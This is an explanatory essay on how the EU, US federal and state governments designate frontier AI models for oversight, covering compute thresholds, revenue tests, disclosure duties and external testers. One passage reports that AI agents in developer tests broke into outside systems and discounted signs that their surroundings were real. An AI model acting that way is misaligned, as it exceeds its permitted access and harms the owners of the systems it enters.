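# How governments designate frontier AI models for oversight, and what part external evaluators play

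## What a frontier model is, and who oversees it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best known are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other programs on a user's behalf. The European Union, the US federal government and several US states now oversee such models, or have set up the means to. None of them treats all AI models alike, so each has had to decide which models qualify for this oversight.

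The set of frontier models changes over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, listed eight noteworthy examples as of March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Fourteen months later, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven. The lists share six developers but no models. The memo also mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because of the models' hacking ability, yet its entry for Anthropic is Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use. A law has to settle whether an unreleased model counts as a frontier model.

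The EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives "general-purpose" a legal definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. A chess engine doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Researchers often use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. The Act also singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model could meet it one year and fall short two years later without changing.

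### Training, release and testing

Developers make a model by training it. A program processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) until the model's predictions fit the data well. The parameters are billions of numbers that together determine the model's output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton uses the analogy of an abacus, where compute would be roughly the number of times the beads move.

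Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Besides these refusals, safeguards include filters that scan conversations for signs of weapons work and limits on who can get an account. Safeguards usually leave the model's underlying abilities in place, so a thorough tester measures both what the model can do and what an ordinary user can get it to do.

Developers tend to release models in stages. A developer may use a model in-house, then give it to a few chosen customers, then sell access to everyone. EU law focuses on "placing on the market", which is the first time someone supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company's free download counts under this wording, and supplying the model to a few selected European firms would seem to count too. The definition of a general-purpose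 model excludes models used for research and prototyping before that point. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a different sequence, in which the government gets access first, followed by "trusted partners" (organisations with early access to a model).

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others release open-weight models, whose weights the public can download and train further (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, and a skilled user can train away many of its refusals, but any outsider with enough computing power can test it without asking permission.

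An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are open-ended, such as when specialists spend days trying to coax a model into helping with an attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare models with one another or with a threshold. Scale AI released one called DualChem in October 2026. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An audit checks whether a developer's practices and statements meet a stated standard. Auditors may use evaluations as evidence, but they may also review documents and conduct interviews.

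### Why governments single out a few models

The usual argument is that the gravest harms would come from the most capable models. The AI Act's term is "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, names the main worries, including offensive hacking and lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also mentions "unintended issues of control", meaning a model acting against the intentions of the people who run it.

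The hacking abilities of frontier models have put the most pressure on governments. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public over safety concerns, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described a new class of models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed. By the time that article appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so one company withholding its model could not solve the problem for long.

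Evidence on loss of control is newer and harder to interpret. 高 reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic added that its models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The test set-up is arguably to blame for part of this. The biological concern, that a model might guide a novice through steps that used to need an expert, is more of a forecast. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, and argue that policymakers should consider modelling and simulation as well as harms already observed.

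A short list of models also spares the great majority of AI developers the expense of looking for these dangers, which takes specialists, time and secure facilities.

The short list leaves a lot out, though. Sexton, who favours regulating frontier models, points out that scams, deepfakes and discrimination don't require a frontier model, and that laws covering only models miss platforms such as OpenClaw, which connect a model to a computer's functions. Recital 110 itself ties risk to a model's capabilities, reach and access to tools, and to its developer's release strategy. Capability is a poor measure of total harm, although high capability is still a reason to examine a model closely.

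### Three decisions

A government that wants to oversee frontier models has to decide which models to cover, what their developers must disclose, and who tests them. Suppose a company called Northfield has trained a model called Heron using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell access to it in Europe and the United States.

EU law presumes that Heron counts as a frontier model because it is a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP. Heron falls below the 10^26 threshold used by California and New York. The federal order sets no compute threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether Heron is a "covered frontier model" after classified tests of its hacking ability, and Northfield cannot determine this on its own.

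Northfield's disclosure duties follow from that. In the EU, it must produce a copyright policy, a summary of its training data and technical documentation. It also has cybersecurity and reporting duties there because Heron is a model with systemic risk. The two state laws require incident reporting and transparency reports with risk assessments, but neither law requires these of Northfield for Heron.

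EU officials can demand access to Heron to test it. US federal officials can get access for up to 30 days if Northfield chooses to give it. California's frontier law gives the state no right to access Heron. Testing also depends on disclosure, since evaluators who do not know which tools and safeguards Heron will ship with may spend weeks testing the wrong version.

Now suppose that Northfield publishes Heron's weights. The compute count would not change, so the EU presumption would still apply. People who described the US federal framework to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) said that it covers only closed models. If they were right, Heron would drop out of the US testing programme.

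These decisions don't always come in this order. If capability determines which models count, somebody has to test Heron before anyone knows whether it is on the list, and whoever designs that test has a large say in what the list contains. Bommasani and colleagues treat disclosure, third-party assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents as separate interventions, and advise governments to choose a threshold for each that suits its goal. For example, a state could reasonably ask fifty developers for a document but send testers to only five.

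### The institutions

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models and are responsible for them. EU law calls these developers "providers", a term that also covers a company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an article on a law firm's website.

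In the United States the civilian tester is CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and works with developers by voluntary agreement. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The NSA, the much larger US signals-intelligence agency, holds the power to designate models under the June order. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. State authorities, mainly in California and New York, enforce their own frontier laws.

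The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Private evaluators include companies such as Scale AI and non-profits such as Epoch AI, which tracks the compute used to train major models and runs benchmarks. They evaluate models under contract, by agreement with a developer, or through public access.

### Chronology

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
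- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds it.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's rules for classifying general-purpose models begin to apply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page records.
- January 2026: California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes effect.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos without releasing it to the public; binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, traces the June order to this event.
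- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up the covered frontier model designation.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains the power to enforce the general-purpose model rules, a year after they began to apply, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains.
- 3 August 2026: A White House official announces that the voluntary testing framework is complete, without disclosing its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

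### Rules and discretion

Designation brings a model or its developer under oversight duties, either by a rule or by an official's discretionary decision. Anyone who has the facts can apply a rule, so a developer, a journalist and a regulator should all reach the same answer. A discretionary decision takes effect only when the official makes it, and until then the developer can only guess the outcome.

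According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act uses both a compute threshold and designation by qualitative judgment. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and Northfield's engineers can estimate Heron's total before they start training. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the top models. An annex lists the criteria it must consider. Sexton notes that California and New York gave their authorities no explicit power to add models by qualitative judgment.

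Executive Order 14409 instructs officials to determine a threshold, which may well be a precise test score. But the benchmarking process is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Even if officials apply the threshold as a rule, the outcome looks discretionary to anyone who doesn't know the threshold, including a developer waiting for an answer.

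Rules also involve judgment. Apart from the compute presumption, Article 51 calls for assessing high-impact capabilities with "appropriate" technical tools, including benchmarks, and someone must decide which tools are appropriate. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold as technology changes, so a developer that plans around the current threshold is partly guessing what officials will do next.

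A rule based on a numerical threshold gives developers notice and treats rivals equally. But it may miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train and cover a harmless one that was expensive to train. An official with discretion can respond to each model individually, but this takes longer and depends on the official's competence and motives. A training compute threshold is the closest thing to a pure rule that any of these governments has adopted.

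## Designation by training compute

For a large language model, engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two to run the model forwards and make a prediction, and about four to work backwards and calculate how each parameter should change.

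The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those P should be the number of active parameters.

Suppose Northfield, the invented company from the previous section, trains a successor to Heron called Osprey. It has 400 billion active parameters, and Northfield trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just under half the 10^26 that California and New York use.

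Northfield can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they reached. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed in practice. At this rate, 20,000 H100s would need about eight weeks to train Osprey.

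The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### What goes into the total

After this first stage, called pre-training, most developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. If this takes Northfield another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Osprey's total training compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP at release.

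The European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for any operation that updates the parameters and for generating training data that isn't publicly accessible. If Osprey generates 100 answers and Northfield trains it on the best ten, Northfield has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The same rule seems to apply to Osprey's attempts during reinforcement learning. Northfield may leave out safety tests, failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and the training of a separate model that scores Osprey's attempts.

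California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose that a year after release, Northfield gives Osprey another 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes Osprey a frontier model under California law without a new pre-training run. The EU total also grows, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of one lifecycle.

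According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies Osprey becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Osprey as first released, that threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains that the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

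Oddly, a company that knows Osprey's total could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and still not count as a provider, while one that doesn't know the total would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24. The larger figure is nearly twice the amount that would bring a newly trained model under the EU's heaviest duties. Most fine-tuning uses far less than either amount, so the discrepancy will rarely matter, but it could matter for a company that does a very large reinforcement learning run on somebody else's open-weight model.

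### The thresholds and their legal effect

| Instrument | Threshold | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | In use, not binding on developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | In force |
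| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risks | In force |

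The two state laws combine the compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue.

The Commission set the EU's lower threshold, for general-purpose models, at 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. But a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

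The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 have different legal effects. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that exceeding the EU threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be classified as systemically risky. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models that used less compute. Under the executive order, exceeding the threshold was both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to be covered, at least until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition. A general-purpose model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP was therefore not covered, whatever its capabilities.

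California's legislators tried two other designs in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The second criterion would have covered capable models trained with less compute, but legislators removed it after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. The final version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded models that used that much compute but cost less.

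### The case for compute, claim by claim

People who favour compute thresholds argue that developers can measure compute, that they know the figure before training ends, that small developers stay below the threshold, and that compute tracks capability.

#### Measurement

*Legal Considerations* describes training compute as a straightforward metric that people can easily measure, monitor and verify. This is mostly true for the developer, Northfield, which has the records, but measurement is much harder for outsiders. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025, and rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on little more than comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is almost the whole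 distance between the EU and American thresholds.

When a developer publishes nothing that helps estimate a model's training compute, Epoch infers it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they used more.

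Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own training compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking the figures. Some partial checks exist. Cloud companies keep billing records of chip-hours, and software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, although researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. The H100 already contains counters that track operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with purpose-built governance mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

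A developer determined to hide a large run might also split it across many small computing clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses several countermeasures, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Another is asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though competent adversaries might evade this. I expect few large companies would go to such lengths to avoid the current laws, which mostly require paperwork and testing. A law that banned the training of a model would give them a much stronger motive.

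#### Notice before training ends

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because they reserve chips and plan the run months ahead. The European Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A capability test can't give this much warning, because there is no finished model to test yet.

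However, the warning is reliable only if the developer follows its plan. Osprey exceeded 10^26 a year after its release because of a training round that Northfield may not have planned when it started training the model. The Commission therefore tells developers whose first estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model is in use.

#### Small developers

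A university group or a start-up of ten people will rarely spend enough to train a model at this scale. At 2024 prices, a model above 10^26 FLOP would have cost more than $100 million, according to *Legal Considerations*. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it cost "a few $10M's to train".

Compute thresholds can still cover medium-sized developers. Epoch estimates that the French company Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for its successor. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. A fixed threshold also exempts fewer developers over time, because computing gets cheaper.

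#### Capability

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which is why Epoch can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. But two models that fell below the EU threshold performed like models above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores. A Llama-3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25.

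Four of the eight frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues listed (see the previous section) are among Epoch's 33: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 (in its Pro version). The other four, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S, are not. This is a rougher test, because some of those four could be among Epoch's 22 uncertain cases and the eight were examples rather than a ranking. Still, the threshold may miss up to half of the eight, which makes it a coarse way to identify frontier models.

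The threshold also captures models that are no longer at the frontier. Epoch's 33 include the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, which newer models had long overtaken by 2025. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have captured far fewer outdated models but missed more frontier models. Among the eight models, Grok-3 is the only one for which Epoch gave a numerical estimate above 10^26.

Comparable compute figures for 2026 models are scarce. Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If that projection is roughly right, even the higher American threshold now covers several times as many models as most people would call frontier. Some of the additional models will be older ones that have fallen behind.

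### How a model can be capable and stay below

Algorithmic efficiency is the most general cause. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so over time a fixed threshold misses more models whose capabilities would have been alarming when legislators set it. The largest training runs also keep growing. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, so the threshold also covers more models that are unremarkable for their time.

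A developer can also deliberately stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four techniques identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute than usual on inference (running the model after training). Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is another such technique.

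**Distillation.** The Commission lets a developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose another company trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of Osprey's output. It can leave out the 6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Osprey. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Osprey uses about two operations per active parameter to generate each token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole text, and this counts because the text isn't public. The total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If someone had already published the same text online, the total would be only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

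The Commission leaves out public synthetic data for a practical reason, which is that a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet. It gives no such reason for leaving out the teacher's training compute. Counting all of that compute would also produce an absurd result, because a tiny model that learned a little from Osprey would then carry the same duties as Osprey. Only a test can show how much of the teacher's ability a student picks up.

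A developer can start from an existing model's weights, add parameters and continue training, or merge the weights of several models. The EU guidelines require the developer to include the compute used to train the weights it reuses in its total. But a developer who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much compute its training took, and then has to rely on the kind of estimate that Epoch makes.

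Fine-tuning a relatively small model on the right data may make it dangerous in one field while hardly changing its total training compute. Executive Order 14110 partly allowed for specialised models by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. No similar threshold is now in force.

Using more compute at inference can improve a model's answers, either by letting it reason for longer or by letting it try a problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the training compute saved surely varies between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as it often can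 with software exploits, and help less with advice on growing a pathogen.

None of the EU, US and UK instruments that Ansari surveys imposes duties based on inference compute. Such duties would be hard to set with a compute threshold, because the customer often decides how long a model runs, after its release. High running costs limit how many people can run a model for a long time, but an attacker who needs one good exploit only has to pay once.

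Reuse should worry a regulator less than distillation or heavy inference. It is mainly a record-keeping problem, and the Commission has written a rule for it. With distillation and heavy inference, even an accurate count of training compute can be misleading, so better record-keeping wouldn't help.

### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI projected these numbers with a statistical model. It first projected the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of training runs. It then assumed that the compute of other AI models would be distributed below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, drew simulated models from that distribution, and counted how many exceeded a given threshold.

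xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. The projections from there are as follows.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue, with a $200 billion cluster by 2030 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: spending reaches about $1 trillion for one cluster | about 80 | 528 |

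The spread is wide, but the count rises steeply in every scenario. The count is also likely to be too low in some respects, because Epoch includes only announced models that it considers "notable" and counts all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. A regulator that treated each version separately would have more models to oversee. The undercount is large for thresholds far below the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, of which it considered 156 notable.

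*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a similar method. It modelled several ways future releases might be distributed across different amounts of compute, then counted the models above each threshold. It estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The two forecasts rely mainly on the same Epoch dataset, so they confirm each other less than two independent studies would.

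Even the low end is more than a small regulator could examine closely, which has kept the EU threshold under review for over a year. Bertuzzi reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on updating it, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April. The European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

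Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would sharply reduce the number of models above the threshold for a while, but on Epoch's median projection, the EU's count would pass 200 again within a few years. In the meantime, the higher threshold would let more models like Osprey's student escape designation.

### Compute as a first screen

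Many defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. They argue that compute only has to identify, early and with little effort, the models that deserve a closer look, not measure their risk. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as change its value. Ansari reviews the ways around the threshold but still considers it a useful pre-screen.

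*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some think the thresholds are desirable if governments execute them well, and others would use them only alongside closer proxies for risk. The researcher Sara Hooker would avoid them altogether, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. The paper suggests hybrids, such as a threshold based on both compute and evaluation results.

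I think the defence of compute thresholds as a first screen is right as far as it goes, but its supporters don't always recognise that such a threshold should be set low, even if that produces many false alarms. Wrongly flagging a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, whereas a dangerous model that the screen misses gets no further scrutiny. This is an argument against raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, unless the Commission actually uses its power to designate capable models that fall below it.

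The defence of compute as an initial filter also fits some laws better than others. The EU has something like a second stage, since its officials can add models and developers can argue to have theirs removed. In California and New York, compute almost entirely determines which models count, so there is no later stage. False alarms do less harm there because the duties consist largely of publishing and reporting, but failing to cover a model that needs oversight is just as harmful.

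A proper second stage would have to test what models can do, quickly enough to cover dozens a year. Testers could rule out most models quickly, because a newer model with known results outperforms them in every relevant field. For the rest, testers would need to give the model the tools and running time that a determined user could obtain, since the count of training compute includes neither. They would also have to retest a model after a large round of further training, such as the one that took Osprey past 10^26.

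It would also need a way to find models that never exceeded the threshold, which may be the easiest part to start on. Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for large models it had overlooked by looking for models that scored as well as known large ones. A regulator could run the same search and keep the small models that Epoch was trying to filter out. The search would probably find Osprey's student in the first week if its developer had released it publicly, but it would miss a model kept in-house.

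The regulator would then need a standard to judge these models against. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 used the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That standard is fixed, so almost every new model would eventually meet it, whereas the AI Act's relative standard rises as the field advances. A fixed standard suits a danger that remains when better models appear, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent.

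## Designation by company revenue and by rank among current models

A rule can also designate developers by their size, or models by how they compare with competing models. California and New York each combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. Comparisons with competing models are less common in law, but an industry body and a group of auditing researchers have each written a definition based on them.

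### The revenue test in California and New York

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places these duties on large frontier developers only:

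- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks
- summarise its risk assessments in each model's transparency report, and explain how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

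Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. But the clause on civil penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use it to seek a penalty from a smaller one that illegally hides an incident.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Its penalties also apply to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners and pay a share of the supervising office's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will see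 which ones accept that they count as large.

The $500 million figure came out of political bargaining. A California State Assembly committee first added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to protect smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. New York originally used a spending test, which covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to replace this with California's revenue test, the National Law Review reports. The two states' tests now match, but the change exempts companies that spend heavily on compute and have little revenue.

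### The argument for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. They think much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Testing the finished model would not detect any of these problems, and it would come too late if the company were already using the model in-house, for example to trade on financial markets.

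Their most persuasive example involves a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a much weaker model that has learned from dangerous biological data. Each might look acceptable by itself, and the weaker one might fall below any threshold, but together they could be dangerous. An inspector would have to look at the whole company to notice the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Developers that run models on their own servers are like banks because they keep changing the models and safeguards. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which leave the developer's control much as a pill does.

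Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or running.

These are good reasons for the duties to cover a company's conduct, but they don't settle what should trigger those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could cover all of a company's risky activities once it had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 partly does this, since the framework has to address in-house use, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance. But the framework applies only to frontier models, so it might not cover the weak biology model in their example.

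They suggest a trigger that covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI last year, or plans to this year. They expect this figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. That is plausible while only five to ten US companies meet the threshold, by their estimate, but a fixed dollar figure also becomes outdated. In Epoch AI's median projection, a single computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and $1 billion a year may by then be an ordinary research budget.

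A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long dealt with such tricks, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that small developers will eventually build models that help people make biological weapons, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislators acknowledged the same gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may one day need additional legislation.

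### Three hard cases

A federal bill uses both revenue and spending as criteria. As introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model above the compute threshold and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

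Suppose Northfield, whose model Osprey has passed 10^26 FLOP, spent $3 billion on AI last year and earned $200 million. It would count as large under the federal bill and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, but not in California or New York. If Northfield had no product and no revenue, it would fall outside the federal bill's definition too, even if it spent $20 billion.

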